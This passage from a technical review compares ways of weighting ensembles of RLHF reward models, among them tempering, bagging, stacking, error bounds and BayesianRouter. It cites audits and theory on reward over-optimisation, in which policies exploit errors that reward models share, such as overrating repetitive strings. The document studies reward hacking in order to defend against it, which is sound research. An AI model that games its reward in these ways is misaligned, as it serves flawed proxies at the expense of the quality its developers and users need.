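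In another test, one source gave toast a reward of 1 point and the other gave cake a reward of between 0.01 and 0.7 points. When the rewards were added, the agent always made toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward was least likely to override the smaller, though the agent sometimes did nothing at all. When the likelihoods were multiplied, the agent did not make cake even when both sources favoured it, because the posterior for cake's value had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was undesirable.

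A weighted average of reward models resembles the additive method. Whatever the weights, the policy receives a single score, which gives it no incentive for caution when the models conflict. But MIRD would be hard to use with language models. Its experiments used rewards linear in a few features and gave the agent the environment's rules. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that drawing even one reward from the distribution could require a prohibitive amount of computation in realistic settings.

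### Tempered likelihoods

Developers who want to keep evidence weights could make them less extreme by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, as if they had less data. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) proposes this after finding that more data can make Bayesian weights worse. Grünwald and van Ommen fitted regressions that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly poor models with more and more variables. Each of these models was far from the truth, but their average was much closer to it. Grünwald and van Ommen call η the "learning rate" and propose choosing it from the data with a method named Safe Bayes.

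If the models have no parameters to learn, tempering multiplies the gap between their log evidences by η. The runner-up that trailed by 100 nats would get a weight of 0.007 with η = 0.05 and 0.27 with η = 0.01. But any fixed η only delays the concentration of weight on one model, because ten times as many comparisons would produce a gap ten times as large.

When the models do have parameters, tempering can make the choice of prior matter more. Tempering multiplies the log-likelihood and its curvatures in the Laplace formula by η. The Occam factor then contributes −½ Σ log(1 + ηh_i/λ), which changes much less than the log-likelihood if the prior is diffuse. At η = 0.01, a lead of 100 nats in fit shrinks to 1 nat. But for a model with 50 effective parameters and a sufficiently diffuse prior, making the prior ten times wider still lowers the log evidence by about 115 nats. Developers could avoid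 this by raising the finished evidence to the power η, which shrinks both effects by the same factor. They would still have to choose η, and if they chose it by testing predictions on held-out data, they could use the same data to choose the weights directly.

### Bagged posteriors

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, address the instability by averaging the weights over resampled datasets:

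1. Draw M comparisons at random, with replacement, from the N available.
2. Compute the evidence weights on this sample.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and average the weights.

They prove what bagging does when two models are almost equally good. Let e = δ√N/s be the better model's expected lead divided by the lead's standard deviation, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In large datasets, the better model's ordinary weight is close to 1 with probability Φ(e) and close to 0 otherwise. Its bagged weight is Φ(√(M/N) · W), where W varies between datasets and is normal with mean e and variance 1.

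In the earlier example with 50,000 comparisons and s = 0.3, e is 1.49. The table applies the theorem to it:

| Method | Median weight of the better model | Chance that its weight is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence weights | 1.00 | 7% |
| Bagged, M = 50,000 | 0.93 | 0.3% |
| Bagged, M = 29,000 | 0.87 | 0.08% |
| Bagged, M = 3,300 | 0.65 | Almost zero |

The two smaller values of M are N^0.95, which Huggins and Miller recommend as a default, and N^0.75, which they suggest when the models are badly misspecified and data are plentiful. A smaller M makes the weights more equal. If the models are equally good and M = N, the bagged weight is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so bagging makes the weights less extreme, but they still depend partly on chance.

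Huggins and Miller tested bagging on the evolutionary tree of 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of how genetic sequences change. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees with a combined probability of 99%. With ordinary Bayesian weights, the simplest model's set shared at most 0.2% of its probability with the other models' sets. With bagging, every pair of sets overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. When one of the candidates is true, bagged weights are slightly more cautious than necessary.

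Applying the method directly to reward models would mean retraining each one about 100 times. Training each model once and resampling its predictions on held-out comparisons takes less compute. This resembles Yao and colleagues' softened version of pseudo-BMA, which predicted less well than stacking. The theory also assumes independent observations, so developers should resample whole prompts if several comparisons share a prompt.

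Tempering and bagging still score each model separately, so neither rewards a model for predicting well where the others predict poorly. In the earlier example, model A predicted annotators better on accuracy and model B on tone. With 10,000 comparisons, B gets a weight of less than 0.0001 from bagging with M = N^0.75, about 0.0005 from tempering with η = 0.01, and 0.3 from stacking.

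## Whether fit to comparisons predicts safety under optimisation

The main objection to stacking also applies to evidence weights. Both depend on comparisons that annotators have already made, which may include few of the responses that optimisation produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore distinguishes whether a reward model predicts existing labels from whether it stays reliable in the regions that optimisation reaches. Both methods will give too much weight to a model that predicts the labels well but is unreliable in those regions.

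### Benchmark accuracy and optimised policies

Accuracy is a good guide when optimisation pressure is light. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on picking the one correct response out of four, and used 113 of them for best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on those tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker. Among the 17 reward models used to train policies, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they shared the policy's base model and their training prompts resembled the policy's. Some of the highest-scoring models, which accuracy-based weights would have favoured, had started from a different base model and often failed to improve the policy.

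Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast between the two kinds of optimisation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policy's performance under best-of-n, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. Accuracy best predicted the results of reinforcement learning when it was measured on pairs of a very good response and a middling one, and the results of best-of-n when it was measured on pairs of a middling response and a poor one.

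*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much lower rank correlations. On its own benchmark they are 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and on two others they are at most 0.14. These values are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they come from only six reward models. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the low figures are weak evidence.

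An average over many comparisons can also hide the failure that matters most. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robotics case in which evaluation of a visual reward model hid its errors on the subset of cases that optimisation amplified. The robot's success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common, so monitoring overall quality would not have revealed the problem.

### Errors among the highest-scored responses

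*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for why some errors matter much more than others. It rescales the gold reward r* so that the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response at 0.8 is then better than 80% of them. The proxy score is r = f(r*), where f can reorder the responses but keeps the scores evenly distributed.

When a policy exactly solves the KL-penalised problem, the probability of a response with proxy score u grows in proportion to exp(u/β). The policy's average gold reward, which here equals its win rate against the starting policy, is

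∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response that the proxy scores at u. The KL divergence depends only on β, so errors in the proxy do not change how far the policy moves, only where it goes.

At β = 0.1 the divergence is 1.3 nats. The 10% of responses with the highest proxy scores get 63% of the probability and the lowest-scoring 10% get 0.008%, so an error in the top group counts roughly 8,000 times as much as the same error in the bottom group.

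Zhang and colleagues compare proxies that rank some of the responses in exactly the reverse order. Applying their formula to proxies that reverse either the worst half or the best half gives these win rates:

| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
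| 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half of responses does almost no harm, but reversing the ranking of the best half causes over-optimisation, because the policy concentrates on responses that are only average.

Yet the two faulty proxies predict comparisons equally well. Each orders a random pair wrongly only if both responses fall in its reversed half, so each is right 75% of the time. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the two proxies also have the same expected log-likelihood, by symmetry. Comparisons between the starting policy's responses therefore give no reason to prefer the harmless proxy. With a large dataset, weighting by evidence would probably still put nearly all the weight on one of the two, as it did with the equally wrong models of a fair coin.

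Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a proxy that correctly identifies and orders the best 40% of responses comes close to the optimal win rate, even if it ranks all the rest wrongly.

The theory assumes that a response's score depends only on its true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. It therefore cannot describe a proxy that ranks ordinary responses well but overrates an occasional repetitive one. The exponential weighting suggests that such errors matter for the same reason, which is that the policy's quality depends on the highest-scoring responses.

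The experiments used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model checked each response against it. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 refine the rubrics by looking for differences between two responses to the same prompt. Both responses came from a "good" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one version and from a "great" one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in another. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the resulting policy with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

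The table shows how often each set of rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on pairs of weak and strong responses, followed by the policies' win rates, all in percent:

| Rubrics refined with | Accuracy, weak pairs | Accuracy, strong pairs | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2 | 40.3 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 67.9 | 42.2 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
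| One great pair | 66.7 | 45.8 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 68.9 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 69.8 | 47.9 | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Some accuracies are below 50% because ties counted as errors. Refining the rubrics on one great pair instead of one good pair made them slightly less accurate on weak responses and more accurate on strong ones, and it produced better policies in all three domains. This fits the theory, although each accuracy was measured on 1,000 prompts, so differences of a point or two are within sampling error. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with unrefined rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then got worse quickly. The diverse rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

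Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the policies, so that a mismatch between two judges could not explain the results. On HealthBench, whose criteria come from medical experts, the health policies' scores also rose from 0.300 with the unrefined rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse ones.

None of this work involved weighting an ensemble, but it suggests how to improve the data used to set the weights. Developers who use stacking could hold out comparisons between very good responses, written by stronger models if necessary. Such responses may be easier to use for testing than for training. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 responses from stronger models to the training data of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, but this did not make the model a better guide for the policy.

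### Shared error and disagreement

An ensemble's safety also depends on whether its members make the same errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the scores of J reward models on a common scale and write the score of model j as

r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y).

Here q is the response's true quality, and b_j is an offset that depends only on the prompt x, so it cannot change which response wins. The error e_j varies between responses, so selection can favour a response for its error rather than its quality.

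In the simplest case e_j = c + u_j, where c is a shared error and the u_j are independent errors with equal variance. With equal weights,

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement means the variance of the members' scores around their average. The shared error appears only in the first formula. Take five reward models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1. Their disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of the ensemble's error is 1.02. With no shared error and Var(u) = 1, the disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance only 0.2. The ensemble whose members agree more closely is five times worse.

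No analysis of the scores alone can recover an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary quantity h(x,y) to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. If every model in an ensemble gives a string of repetitions 9 points, the string might deserve 9, or it might deserve 1 and the models might share an error of 8. The models' disagreement is zero in both cases, so even the penalty that Hahami and colleagues derive from an imagined adversary would deduct nothing.

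Only outside information can distinguish the two cases. Annotators' comparisons provide it for the kinds of response they cover, but for other kinds developers have to rely on assumptions about how the models generalise.

A stronger reward model is an imperfect substitute for annotators, because independent noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the ensemble's members. Afrin and Shihab simulated an ensemble whose error had a variance of 0.625. When they measured it against one noisy judge, the variance appeared to be as high as 1.63. Using two judges with independent errors, they could cancel the noise and got estimates of 0.62. On open-ended prompts, however, two real reward models from different families gave scores with a correlation of −0.21, so at least one of them was a poor judge.

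### A bound on overstatement

Suppose a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest weighted score, using weights w that add up to one. Afrin and Shihab bound how much this score overstates the response's quality. They assume that the errors have mean zero over the candidates and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with covariance matrix Γ. The weighted error z of any one response then satisfies E[exp(λz)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2), where v = wᵀΓw. The proof has three steps:

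1. For any λ > 0, the expected value of the largest of the K errors is at most (1/λ) log E[exp(λ · max z)].
2. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials, so this is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
3. Choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) makes the expression as small as possible.

Apart from the weighted prompt offset, the expected overstatement is therefore at most

√(2v log K).

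On average, the selected response's true quality is below the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. If Γ is invertible and weights can be negative, v is smallest when the weights are proportional to Γ⁻¹1, where 1 is a vector of ones. If the errors are independent, each model's weight is then proportional to the inverse of its error variance.

Consider two reward models whose errors on the candidates are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The first has higher evidence by 10 nats, perhaps because it fits the annotated comparisons slightly better, or because the second has a wider prior. Evidence weights then give the first model 0.99995. With K = 1,000 the bounds are:

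| Weights | v | Bound | Bound with a shared error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (evidence, rounded) | 1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (equal) | 0.3125 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.2, 0.8 (minimum variance) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The evidence weights allow more than twice as much overstatement as the minimum-variance weights, and equal weights are close to the best possible.

The last column adds a shared error with a variance of 1, which weighting cannot reduce because the weights sum to one. Adding more models, even with otherwise independent errors, could not lower the bound below 3.7, and the difference between good and bad weights matters much less than it does without the shared error.

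Weights can remove a bias that two reward models share if it is stronger in one than in the other. If the second model overrates length twice as much as the first, weights of 2 and −1 cancel the bias. But the negative weight amplifies the models' independent errors, and the developer has to know the size of each bias.

Γ is hard to know for the same reason. It describes errors relative to true quality on the responses that the search will consider, and neither the evidence nor the scores measure those errors. The bound also fails if errors have heavy tails. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given what the search has already found. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses on which the reward models are wrong.

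### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles built from five public reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. In one audit, small language models generated 32 candidates per prompt, and a Llama-based reward model outside the ensemble stood in for true quality. Going from one reward model to four lowered the overstatement of quality from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The quality lost relative to the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The reward models' errors were so correlated that four models reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have. The audit compared particular models, so some of the improvement may come from which ones were added rather than how many.

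A second audit avoided that problem by testing all 31 possible ensembles on school mathematics problems with known answers. It compared six ways of combining scores, and the developers' equivalent of trusting the best-fitting model was to select one on separate calibration data. With all five reward models and 32 candidates, the rules chose a correct solution for this many of 120 test problems:

| Rule | Problems solved |
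|---|---|
| Best single model on calibration data | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models shared causes of error | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Minimum-variance weights | 13 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Average minus disagreement penalty | 13 |

A perfect judge would have solved 44. No difference from the plain average was statistically significant. The language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the audit could have missed a modest advantage.

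The rules differed more clearly in overstatement. On a scale where a correct solution is worth 1 point, the best single model overstated its chosen solutions by 0.104 more than the plain average did, with a 95% interval from 0.067 to 0.144. Minimum-variance weights reduced overstatement by 0.018, but the interval included zero. Averaging all five models also selected correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. The audit gives a reason to avoid putting all the weight on one model, as evidence weights often do, but little reason to estimate covariances instead of weighting equally.

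Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the bound into a guarantee for the mathematics problems, using pairs of solutions to estimate the variance. With 80 pairs the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Fresh labels for the current policy

The best defence of evidence weights, as with stacking, is that developers can ask annotators to compare the current policy's responses and then recompute the evidence on those comparisons.

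Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why more comparisons between the starting policy's responses would not have the same effect. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, training finds the parameters that best approximate human judgement on those responses. If the reward model is misspecified, these are generally not the best parameters for a later policy's responses.

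Ackermann and colleagues propose periodically retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each one by how much more likely the current policy is to produce both responses than the original policy was. They report significantly better results than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks, without new labels. But the method becomes noisy under strong optimisation, as the same correction does in stacking. If optimisation has made each of two responses 100 times as likely, their comparison gets 10,000 times the weight. The method's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

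Developers who do collect new labels have to keep the old labels from outweighing the new ones. Suppose model A leads model B by 90 nats on the original 90,000 comparisons. On 1,000 new comparisons, B does much better, leading by 0.05 nats per comparison, or 50 nats in total. The combined evidence still favours A by 40 nats, so A keeps almost all the weight. If developers use the old comparisons only for training and compute the evidence on the new ones, almost all the weight moves to B.

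New labels can also reveal a shared error without correcting it. Suppose every reward model gives a string of repetitions a 95% chance of beating a sensible answer, but annotators prefer the sensible answer. That label multiplies each model's evidence by 0.05. Developers can see from the fall that something is wrong, but the models' weights don't change, because they depend only on the ratios between the models' evidence. To remove the error, developers have to retrain the reward models on the new labels.

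Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this kind of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a policy against it. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most of the gains came in the first three, and some over-optimisation remained.

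The reward model's training data mattered more than the method of combining reward models. Training a new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest alone, although taking the average or worst-case score came close to the best method when the reward models had 160 million parameters. Restarting the policy from its original state in each round also mattered, because a policy that continued from an over-optimised one was hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

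### A router that updates during training

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes BayesianRouter, a Bayesian method that adapts to the policy without new human labels. It works with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of responses from the current policy, it chooses one of four reward models to rank the pair, and the policy then trains on that ranking. Running one model per pair takes less compute than running the whole ensemble.

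BayesianRouter represents the prompt and both responses as a vector h, and predicts the usefulness of reward model n as hᵀa_n. It keeps a Gaussian posterior for each vector a_n. It chooses a model by Thompson sampling, drawing one sample from each posterior and picking the model with the highest predicted usefulness. Models whose usefulness is uncertain therefore have some chance of being chosen. BayesianRouter then observes a signal of how useful the chosen model was and updates that model's posterior by Bayesian linear regression.

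The signal is the rescaled negative of the DPO loss on the pair. Before rescaling, it equals log σ(m), where m is the policy's implied reward for the response the reward model preferred minus its implied reward for the other. These implied rewards depend on how much training has raised each response's probability. The signal is therefore high when the reward model agrees with the policy. If the policy favours response A by 2 points, a reward model that chooses A gets −0.13 before rescaling and one that chooses B gets −2.13, even if B is better.

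This signal depends on the reward models, because the policy was trained on their decisions. A reward model that trained the policy to write repetitions can later gain weight because the policy now favours repetitions too. The posterior estimates which model will give labels that the policy can easily fit, which is different from the probability that the model is right.

Wu and Lu acknowledge that the signal might favour models that agree with a flawed policy, and offer two defences. They argue that a poor reward model should keep a low loss only on a narrow range of responses, and that the other models' labels will soon move the policy out of that range. They also argue that good reward models give more consistent labels, which lead to lower losses over time. Both defences assume that the models' errors differ. If all four models share a bias, their labels will be consistent and will not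 move the policy away from that bias.

Human judgement does enter through the prior. Before policy training, Wu and Lu train the router on 50,402 human-labelled comparisons to predict which reward model will be right, and use the result as the prior mean for each a_n. The table compares versions with and without this prior. The first two columns give win rates against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4, and the third gives accuracy on school mathematics problems, all in percent:

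| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model on each test | 61.9 | 64.8 | 74.5 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 |
| Router with updates but no human-trained prior | 61.0 | 63.2 | 74.4 |
| Router with the prior but no updates | 61.6 | 64.4 | 74.7 |
| BayesianRouter, with both | 63.2 | 66.2 | 75.7 |

The full system did best on all three tests, so the updates seem to help, but a more direct test suggests that they add little to its accuracy. Wu and Lu replayed 2,939 human-labelled pairs and counted how often the chosen reward model picked the right response. The full system was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the prior alone, a difference of about nine pairs. The updates alone were right 85.7% of the time, only slightly better than choosing a reward model at random (84.5%) and worse than always using the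 best single model (87.7%).

Wu and Lu also removed every pair that all four reward models got wrong, since no router could have labelled those correctly. This is reasonable for testing a router, but it excludes the errors that all four models share. To get an independent signal, developers could ask annotators to judge a small random sample of the policy's new pairs, and credit the chosen reward model only when it agrees with the annotators. The same labels would also show how often all four models are wrong together.
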